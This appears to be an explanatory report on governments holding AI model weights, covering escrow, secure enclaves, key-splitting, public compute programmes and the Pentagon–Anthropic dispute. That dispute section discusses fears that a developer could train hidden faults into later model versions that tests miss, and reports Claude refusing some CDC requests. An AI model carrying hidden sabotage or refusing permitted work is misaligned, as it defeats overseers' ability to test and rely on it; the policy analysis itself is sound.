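# Keeping publicly trained AI model weights in government custody or on public hosting

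## What does it mean for a government to keep a model's weights?

Government custody of AI model weights is a proposed condition on public support for AI development. A state that supplies the computing power to train a model would keep the trained model, or a copy of it, on machines the state controls. The proposal grows out of public compute, which is computing power that a state owns, pays for or allocates, through programmes such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource and the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking. Governments usually attach conditions to the computing time they grant, but those conditions are hard to enforce once the computing ends and the developer has its model. Custody is one way to address this problem, but the term covers several different arrangements, and some give a state much less power than the name suggests.

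### Weights, checkpoints and inference

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a network of connected nodes in which each weight is the strength of a connection. During training, software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a general base model. Post-training then refines that model for particular uses and needs less computing. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. In inference, a computer runs a user's request through the trained model's weights to produce an answer.

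The example model, invented for illustration, has one trillion weights of two bytes each and was trained on public compute worth $100 million. Its weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 104 days. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. Twenty-five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold the weights, and a few more provide working memory. This is why *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a regulator to approve advanced AI, says that getting hold of a model's weights is as good as having trained it, without the expense.

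A government that keeps a model's weights also needs software that matches the model's design, or it could end up with two terabytes of data it cannot use. Which checkpoint it keeps also matters. Holding the final weights withholds little from a developer that has already taken an earlier checkpoint, such as the base model, because the developer can do the post-training elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use.

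### The enforcement problem

Before training starts, the state can refuse to provide computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of companies that rent out computing power, describes how a provider could withhold it until a developer shows that it has taken the steps regulators require, and rates cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists denying cloud access among the controls deployable today. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions for governing advanced AI, and access to chips is a key reason to take part in each.

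The government's threat to withhold computing weakens as it delivers that computing. Halfway through the example model's training run, the government has $50 million of computing left to withhold, and the developer already has a checkpoint. By the last day, there is none left to withhold. Once the developer copies the two-terabyte model to its own machines or a commercial cloud, the government has only the developer's promise, for example to test each new version before release or to serve public hospitals at cost. Closing the developer's account then hurts the developer only if it wants more computing from the same source.

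*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates computing power high in excludability, meaning how easily one party can keep others from using a thing, but rates trained models only medium. Chips are scarce physical objects, while a model is a file whose copies are easy to transfer and need so little computing to run that they are very hard to find. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, that file is the whole product for many providers.

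*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data under certain conditions. The trust would need to check that a developer deploys the model it agreed to train. If the developer uses a cloud company, the trust can give that company a hash of the approved weights, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, and the company can refuse to run anything that doesn't match. This check doesn't work if the developer uses its own hardware. If nobody else has the final weights either, the trust can verify almost nothing, which the paper lists as a limitation. A government that supplies chips instead of data has the same problem.

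A government can use the law to restrict access to a model without holding its weights. In June 2026 the US developer Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models after a US government directive, which came three days after the launch of Fable 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models*, a note from the law firm Bristows, says the company could control access because it offered the models as an online service and had not distributed them. The government did not hold the weights, but it depended on a company that was within its reach and complied. Exclusive custody would remove that dependence.

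### Four ways to divide control

Control over a model consists of the power to run it, copy it, change it by further training, and switch it off. Arrangements that are all called custody divide these powers very differently.

Exclusive custody means that the only usable copy of the weights stays on government-run systems. Public hosting means that users, including the developer, reach the model through a service on government-run machines. The two go together because a model that nobody can query is of little use, but a public computing centre can also host a model whose weights anyone may download. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) illustrates the combination. It places weights in enclaves, which are isolated subnetworks that each sit inside a single building. Approved code goes in, answers come out through an API (an interface through which other programs send requests), and controls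 at the boundary stop the weights from leaving. Training, fine-tuning and inference all happen inside. If a government ran the enclave, the developer of the example model could still sell the model's answers and submit further training jobs, but only with the government's consent.

Belfield considers this option for a joint project of the United States and its allies, with a central API serving users in every member country. A looser variant would send the weights to licensed bodies in each country, under monitoring to prevent copying, but each body would be another place from which the weights could leak.

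In weight escrow, the developer keeps its weights and deposits a second copy with an agent, who gives it to the government only after a release trigger such as insolvency or a breach of the agreement. The practice comes from the software industry, where the parties agree on the release conditions in advance, as SCL's *Software Escrow* explains. Commercial agents now advertise it for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* lists bankruptcy, cessation of operations and material breach among its standard triggers, and describes a period in which the developer can dispute a release. The government can't use the weights until a trigger occurs, and even then the developer's copy still works. If the developer of the example model broke its promise to test new versions, escrow would give the government a copy of the model but wouldn't stop the developer from selling untested versions.

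Another possibility is to encrypt the weights and divide control of the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a version called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and the model runs outside approved settings only if an oversight body grants a key. Control can be divided further with a t-of-n scheme, in which a computer splits the key into n shares and any t of them can rebuild it. *EigenAI* (2026) uses such a scheme to protect users' requests and the model's answers. Each holder releases its share only to hardware that proves which software it is running, a procedure called attestation.

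If a model's weights are split into n shares, any t of which can reconstruct them, the choice of t and n determines who has a veto. When the developer and the government hold one share each and both are needed, either can block use of the model, and if either loses its share, neither can use it. If a trustee holds a third share and any two are enough, the trustee and the developer can run the model over the government's objection.

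All this holds only while the readable weights stay inside protected hardware, since anyone who once obtains them unencrypted has no further need of a key. Al Ramiah and colleagues also accept that locking does not prevent misuse by the laboratory that trained the model. The technology is young. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) sets out several routes to a model that runs only if all parties agree:

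- Splitting the weights between the parties. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, tested how much training one party would need to make good the missing part. The answer depended more on which weights were missing than on how many, and they judged the method feasible in some settings where training is very expensive.
- Computing on encrypted numbers, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* puts at about 100 times slower. Existing tools for running encrypted models cope with tens of millions of weights, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The example model has more than ten thousand times as many.
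- Protected hardware. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a service in which the owner of a small add-on to a model and the client who wants to use it each verify the machine for themselves. Inference starts only once the owner has released its key and the client has sent a valid request.

The last of these looks the most practical, though an add-on is a long way from a trillion weights.

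In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps its weights and immediately gives the government a copy, with no agent to hold it and no trigger for its release. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the US government needs roughly this kind of possession, with weights that no vendor can withdraw and that officials can tune on classified data, on isolated machines, without a vendor's involvement. The paper discusses openly released models, but a private copy would serve the same purpose. The government can run and change its copy within the terms of the agreement, but it gains no control over the developer's copy.

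| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Who can copy the weights | Who can change them | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive custody with public hosting | The government; everyone else through its service | The government | The government, or the developer with its consent | The government |
| Weight escrow | The developer; after a release trigger, the government too | The developer; after a release trigger, the government too | The developer; after a release trigger, each party its own copy | The developer; after a release trigger, each party its own copy only |
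| Custody shared through encryption keys | The required key-holders, acting together | Anyone with the encrypted file, but to no use without the key | The required key-holders, acting together | Any holder whose share is indispensable |
| Government copy alongside the developer's | Both, separately | Both | Each party its own copy | Each party its own copy only |

The last column is decisive for the enforcement problem. Exclusive custody lets a government deprive the developer of the model, as do shared keys if the government's share is indispensable. Escrow and a duplicate instead free the government from depending on the developer.

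### Open release, licences and testing

Governments can also ask for measures that resemble custody but leave the developer in full control of its own copy. One is open release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download under a licence. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) recommends it under the heading "public money, public AI". The US telecommunications agency NTIA pointed out in its 2024 report on open models that a developer cannot rescind access to weights it has published. A state that demanded publication cannot rescind access either.

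A government-use licence lets the state use a model that the developer still owns. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that emerging US procurement standards require such licences to be irrevocable, and interprets this as an indirect demand for open weights. But even an irrevocable licence does not itself give the government a copy of the weights. If the example model runs only on the developer's servers and the developer turns them off, the government has grounds to sue but no working model.

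Temporary access for testing gives the state even less. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the software group OpenMined put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave. The method is designed to keep the weights hidden from the government and the questions hidden from the company. The run took under two hours and used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one. A 2026 US executive order, which RUSI describes, also provides for early access, through a voluntary preview that would let officials see new models before anyone else outside the company.

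### What custody might be for

A government that wants to enforce safety conditions needs to be able to monitor a model and stop it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitoring inference works only if it covers every running copy, and that keeping the weights at a few known sites may be the only chance of covering them all. Because a single copy elsewhere would defeat enforcement, the government needs exclusive custody, or shared keys once the hardware is good enough.

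Keeping a public service running is a much more modest aim. A tax office that relies on the example model needs weights it can run if the developer goes bankrupt, but it has no reason to stop the developer from running them in the meantime, so escrow or a duplicate is enough. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI*, an article from the escrow trade, describes escrow as a right to continuity, not ownership, and recommends also depositing deployment instructions and regular updates. Exclusive custody could make continuity worse, because a failure at the government's only site would take the service down for everyone.

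Whether a government copy of the weights helps with secrecy depends on whose secret is at stake. If a foreign state might steal the weights, every further copy adds risk. *Proof of retention*, a forum post, objects to escrow for this reason and suggests that developers regularly publish a mathematical proof that they still hold an archived file, without sending the file to anyone. If the secret is the government's own data, a copy on isolated machines is enough to protect it, because officials can train the model on classified files that the developer never sees.

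Last, the public may want a return on its money. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that when a developer takes private control of a model trained on pooled computing power, pooling has spread the work without spreading control. Most people cannot run a large model even if they may download it, so *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that public institutions should host and maintain models in addition to open release. Public hosting works even if others also hold the weights. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes returning a share of the royalties from discoveries made with state-funded computing to the public machines, which does not require the government to hold any weights. Royalties come due after the computing ends, so the government must rely on a promise to pay, but courts routinely enforce debts. A government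 that wants only a fair return on its $100 million probably does not need custody to get it.

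## What do governments ask for today in return for computing power?

Governments that supply AI developers with computing power mostly ask for an acknowledgement, a publication, a licence or a small shareholding in return. In the European Union, India, South Korea and the United States, the published terms of the main programmes do not require developers to leave their weights on a government machine or deposit a copy with an escrow agent. When a government does want something from the model itself, it usually wants the developer to release the model openly, which makes exclusive custody of the weights impossible.

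### The European Union

Two developers can use the same public supercomputer on different terms because different bodies allocate its time. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers together with European states. It allocates 35% to 50% of a machine's capacity, depending on the class of machine, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, and others allocate the rest. On Leonardo, a supercomputer hosted by the Italian computing centre CINECA, some users hold awards from a separate scheme called ISCRA, according to CINECA's *Acknowledgements in publications*.

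Companies that develop AI apply through the AI Factories, support centres built around these supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), industrial projects can use up to 30% of the joint undertaking's computing time, and scientific projects that use AI up to 25%. Small and medium-sized AI companies pay nothing, while other companies can buy time commercially. *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, from the operators of the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, describes a Fast Lane for requests of up to 50,000 hours on GPUs (the chips used to train most AI models), with approval within four working days, and a Large Scale route for bigger requests. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed for the example model, 50,000 hours are worth $100,000, a thousandth of that model's training cost.

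In return, EuroHPC JU expects users to acknowledge the resource in their publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report when the allocation ends. None of these general duties concerns model weights, though individual calls can add conditions.

Some awards are far larger than the Fast Lane allows. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* reports an award of 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo, through the Large Scale route, to generate training text in several European languages. EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2* lists 7 million node hours over 12 months for an Italian language model. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. Axner (2026), in a presentation on EuroHPC, counts about 145 million node hours awarded to 2,334 projects, so the Minerva award is more than 100 times the average.

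The EU has asked for more in its competitions. In the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four small companies each won €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours on Leonardo or the Finnish machine, according to AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge*. Each company's computing was worth about $4 million at the example price. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* adds that a fifth company received 800,000 hours on a machine in Barcelona. Each winner had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion weights, and then had to either release the model under a licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings.

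Winners could either release their models or publish their results, so a company could use its 2 million hours, write a paper and never publish the weights. A winner that did release its model could still reserve the commercial market for itself. CORDIS reports that winners were obliged to release or publish, but LUMI says only that the organisers expected them to.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the European Commission launched in February 2026, closed that gap. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) sets out the main rules:

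- The model must have at least 400 billion parameters (roughly, weights).
- The winner must follow open science principles, including open weights and an open architecture.
- A private company must lead the project, and the industrial participants must be established in the EU and under EU control.
- The winner receives up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing resources for one year.

In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to receive what Domyn (2026) calls one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever made. The consortium's model will be openly available and cover all 24 official EU languages, according to the announcement *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (European Commission, 2026).

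A 2.5% share of EuroHPC's computing power is probably smaller than the example model's training run. To deliver 50 million chip-hours in a year, that share would have to equal about 5,700 chips running without a break, so the whole network would need about 228,000 chips. EuroHPC JU expects its largest AI Factories to have around 25,000 advanced chips each, so reaching that total would take about nine of them. The comparison is rough because chips differ in speed.

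Neither CINECA's summary of the rules nor the Commission's announcements specify a licence or a place where the finished model must run. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) says only that the challenge should produce open models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. The detailed Guide for Applicants or the grant agreement could add a duty to host the model as an EU public service, but the weights would still have to be open, so anyone else could run it too. The EU control requirement applies to the companies and does not restrict where copies of the model may go.

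### Mistral and the Leonardo supercomputer

The French developer Mistral AI used Leonardo before it sold closed models, but the evidence does not show that it trained a closed model there. In September 2023 it released a small model with 7.3 billion weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use. In its announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company thanked CINECA, EuroHPC and Leonardo's operators for "their resources and help". It also thanked CoreWeave, a commercial cloud company, for help with its own cluster, but did not say how much of the work each machine did. *EU to expand support for AI startups to tap its supercomputers* (2023) confirms that Mistral took part in an early pilot of the EU's scheme.

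According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI*, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership five months after that release to offer Mistral's models on Microsoft's cloud, with Mistral Large as the flagship. Mistral did not release that model's weights. Il Sole 24 Ore describes a strategy of winning over developers with open models while serving paying businesses with Mistral Large and Mistral Medium.

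It is unclear which terms governed the pilot. The general rules at the time (EuroHPC JU, 2021) opened EuroHPC's research programmes to companies that published their results, and set a separate procedure for commercial access. If Mistral was admitted as a research user, its Apache-licensed release went beyond what the rules required, since a paper would arguably have been enough.

The condition also applied only to the work done on the machine. Mistral's engineers could use what they had learned to build the next model on other computers, without owing the EU anything. Custody of the first model would not have changed this, because the company gave that model away and earned its money from later ones. Mistral has continued to decide for itself whether its models are open or closed. Red Hot Cyber's *Mistral AI Unveils Powerful Open Source Models for Advanced AI Applications* (2025) reports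 that the company released a new flagship, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025.

### India

India asks for a licence and sometimes for shares. The government's IndiaAI Mission invited proposals for Indian-built models in January 2025. domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM* (2025) reports that the developer keeps the intellectual property and the government receives a perpetual licence for public use. IndiaAI provides grants, computing credits or both, and may later invest in the company if both sides agree. It received 506 proposals and selected four start-ups in the first round.

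IndiaAI pays out its support in stages as developers reach agreed milestones, which gives it some power over them during training. After the last payment, it has only the licence to rely on.

Much of the hardware isn't government-owned either. Private companies supply the chips in the national computing pool, and one of them, Yotta, provided nearly half of the first 18,693. A government that wanted custody of the weights would have to move them off a private company's machines or get that company to guard them.

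One of the first beneficiaries was Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* (2025) puts its subsidy at ₹98.68 crore (about $11 million) for six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. Running continuously, those chips would deliver about 18 million chip-hours, over a third of the example model's training run.

Accounts differ on how much of the computing bill the state pays. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), a government publication, says that start-ups building models receive up to 25% of their computing costs through a mix of grants and equity. Free Press Journal says up to 40%. One of Sarvam's founders described the deal as computing in exchange for equity, which could suggest that the state covers everything. Dividing the subsidy by 18 million chip-hours gives about ₹55 per hour, and each percentage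 then implies a different price:

| If ₹55 is this share of the price | Full price per chip-hour | Left for Sarvam to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about ₹220 | about ₹165 |
| 40% | about ₹138 | about ₹83 |
| 100% | ₹55 | nothing |

The Press Information Bureau says that users of the national pool pay less than ₹100 per hour, compared with more than ₹200 on world markets. With a 40% subsidy, Sarvam pays ₹83, so only that figure fits the Indian price. The 25% figure could be the same subsidy as a share of the world price, or a different ceiling set later. ₹55, around 60 US cents, seems too low to have been the full price of an hour on an H100.

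The state may still have covered the whole bill, with 40% as a subsidy and the rest in exchange for a future stake in Sarvam. Free Press Journal reports that Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, loans that must turn into shares, in return for GPU support. The government expects to own 1% to 2% of the company, which is valued at about $1.5 billion, so its stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. The unsubsidised 60% of the bill would be about $16 million. These figures are consistent with the state having covered the whole bill, but they don't prove it.

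A stake of 1% or 2% gives taxpayers a share of any profit, but it is too small to let the government decide what Sarvam does with its weights. Open release came later, under public pressure. According to Outlook Business, Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why a model built with taxpayers' money should stay closed when privately funded start-ups were publishing theirs. Sarvam then promised to release its models under permissive licences, and the head of the IndiaAI Mission said the other sponsored language models would be public too. The terms domain-b reported in January did not include open release.

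### South Korea

South Korea supports a group of competing developers and lets each choose its own licence. In its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, teams must design their models and train them from scratch in Korea, without starting from foreign weights. Teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif Technologies entered the 2026 phase. Kim (2026), in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?*, compares the licences of the first three:

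| Model and developer | Licence | Passing on a modified model | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1, SK Telecom | Apache 2.0 | Allowed, including commercially | Standard notices only |
| Solar Open 2, Upstage | Upstage's own | Allowed, including commercially | The name must begin with "Solar" and the origin must be shown |
| K-EXAONE, LG AI Research | LG's own | Commercial supply to others needs a separate agreement | The name must begin with "K-EXAONE" |

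All three licences let a user download the weights, change them and run them commercially. They differ in their rules on supplying a modified model to another company. A hospital could adapt K-EXAONE and run it on its own machines, but a software company would need LG's agreement before selling the adapted weights to hospitals. It could sell adapted A.X K1 weights without anyone's permission. The Ministry of Science and ICT considers a model's usefulness to other companies when it evaluates the teams, but it has not imposed a common licence. Kim points out that this helps to attract strong developers but gives other Korean companies very unequal rights in models that the public helped to fund.

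The computing comes from two large purchases. In 2025 the Korean government funded 13,136 GPUs and assigned 10,456 of them to public use. In 2026 it arranged for 9,704 more, of which 6,376 are for sovereign models, other national projects and supported users. The cloud companies that install and run the chips keep the rest for their own business. The government pays for most of the hardware but does not run it, and its two tenders for a majority publicly owned computing centre found no viable bidder. The cloud companies also manage the storage that holds the developers' data and checkpoints, so custody would begin with a company such as Naver Cloud or Samsung SDS rather than a ministry.

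Escrow has come up in Korea only as a proposal. Kim suggests that a ministry relying on a supported model for an essential service should have a perpetual licence for defined government uses and, where necessary, an escrow deposit of essential code and documentation. The weights of all three models can already be downloaded, so the deposit would cover code and documentation that the ministry could not otherwise get. Kim would also set few conditions for developers that received limited support and stronger ones for those that received large GPU allocations, public data and direct investment.

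### The United States

In the United States, users of public computing mostly have to publish their results or pay. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, whose laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, charges outside users nothing for non-proprietary work if they intend to publish the results in the open literature. Users who want to keep their results proprietary must pay the full cost. The rule also covers the laboratories' X-ray sources and other research facilities. It was written for scientific results, not model weights, so a developer could describe its training method in a journal without releasing the model.

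The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024, gives US researchers and teachers access to computing from federal agencies and companies. It exists mainly to support open research and was not designed to take custody of trained models. Federal agreements often reserve some rights in data for the government, but it is uncertain whether those rights cover model weights.

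Rich developers can avoid the conditions on free computing time by paying, either under a publish-or-pay rule or through commercial access in Europe. The conditions therefore most affect universities and small companies, which need the free computing time. The developers whose models a government would most want to control can usually afford to pay or to train elsewhere.

### Why open release rules out later custody

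Exclusive custody works only while the government holds the sole usable copy. Once a developer has published the weights, a government that changed its mind could remove them from its own servers and order the developer to do the same, but it couldn't find every other copy.

Changing the licence would not help. The Apache licence is irrevocable, so people who already have a model under it may keep using and sharing it. A non-commercial licence, like the one the EU accepted in 2024, gives the developer grounds to sue a company that sells the model, but it doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

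A government could still demand custody of the next version. But if that version builds on published weights, the developer or a competitor can train the same weights further on other machines. Custody would then protect only the improvements made with public computing.

Open release can be the better option for a government that mainly wants continuity. Once the EUROPA model is released, any ministry may download, store and run it without waiting for Domyn to go bankrupt or break a contract. The ministry would also need the matching software, and someone would have to copy the files while they were still online.

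A winner of the Frontier challenge uses the computing power before it has to release its model, so the Commission would have only its contract to rely on if the winner refused. The Commission would be in a stronger position if a copy of the final weights were kept on a EuroHPC machine until the release date and the contract allowed it to publish the model itself if the developer did not. Custody can therefore come only before open release, either for safety testing or as security for the promise to publish.

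## Which models already run on government systems?

Governments already run advanced AI models on machines they control, but they seldom hold the only copy. In the national security cases, a company trained the model, kept it and supplied the government with a copy. Governments hold the only copy mainly when researchers trained the model on confidential health or population records, and the aim is to protect the people in those records. No government in the cases below took the weights in return for computing power.

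### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its o-series reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), it would work with Microsoft to install the model, and researchers at the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network, and by August the machine was running OpenAI's o3. The laboratory's director called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer like Venado (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

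The laboratories want the model for work they cannot discuss with an outside company. Los Alamos says Venado's new subjects include the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. In the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), the head of the agency, which oversees the laboratories, also mentioned analysing diagnostic data and improving the design of experiments. Because the model is on a classified network, scientists can include secret material in their requests without sending it to OpenAI's servers.

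OpenAI trained o3 and offered it to ordinary customers at the same time, so the copy at Los Alamos is an additional one. Running it could take up only a small part of the lab's Venado machine, since the example model needs about 25 chips, or 1% of Venado's 2,560.

The public announcements do not explain how the weights reached New Mexico, whether the laboratory may train them further, or whether it must delete them if the agreement ends. OpenAI kept some influence over how the laboratories use the model. For nuclear security work, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases", with advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. But a company outside a classified network normally cannot reach a machine inside it, so OpenAI probably needs the laboratory's cooperation to stop a use it dislikes.

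In December 2025 the three laboratories still shared the model, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). That month the company also signed a memorandum with the department to explore further projects.

### The Pentagon's copy of Claude

Much more is known about how the US Department of Defense runs Claude, Anthropic's main model, because the department and the company went to court in 2026. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

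Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic hands each model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, then plays no part in running it and cannot see what users ask. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each model before the Pentagon approves it for use.

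Anthropic's terms for these users were looser than its commercial terms. They permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see whether the Pentagon complied.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

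The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not decide such questions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, complained about terms that would constrain the military beyond what the law requires. Thayer (2026) takes the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

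On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, but said it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract, and OpenAI then agreed to supply the military, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology*.

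### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

At first, the Pentagon justified the designation largely by the risk that Anthropic would disable Claude. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a filing in which the department argued that the company might turn off its technology or change the model's behaviour before or during a military operation if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed.

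Michael gave two reasons for taking the danger seriously. He said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked the company's concerns to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

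Anthropic answered with declarations from two executives about how deployment works. A deployed model's weights do not change by themselves. Once the Pentagon has installed the model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The company also cannot patch Claude as a software firm would patch a program. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests and then installs in place of the old one. In April Anthropic also told the appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks.

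The government offered no evidence against this account and changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's true concern. They now feared that the company might "poison" a later version by training hidden faults or its own policy judgments into it.

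Holding the weights protects the government much less against that. Nobody can learn how a model will behave by reading a trillion numbers, so the government has to rely on testing, and tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Failures can also be unintended. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice.

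There are also good replies to the Pentagon's revised argument. Its officials test each new version on prompts that imitate the intended work, and they decide when to install it. They conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. A worry about hidden faults in Claude would also apply to OpenAI's models on Venado. Anthropic differed, by the government's own account, in that officials no longer trusted the company.

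### What the courts decided

Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws. The first lets it exclude a supplier when an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, set aside the designation under that law. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She also blocked agencies from carrying out the president's wider ban, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

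The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by any person, and challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges discussed at length how unpredictable AI models are. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the same two judges upheld Anthropic's exclusion, and the third dissented.

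The judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Under that definition, a company that openly shapes what its model will do can be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

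Anthropic also argued that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling leaves the Pentagon's exclusion in place.

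The dispute is a useful test of what an extra copy is worth, whoever wins. The Pentagon had a working model that its developer could not switch off. That is an advantage over a company's online service, which the company can suspend, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June. But the Pentagon still considered itself dependent on Anthropic because it wanted later versions. The government itself decided to stop using the copy. In March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

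### Models trained on confidential records

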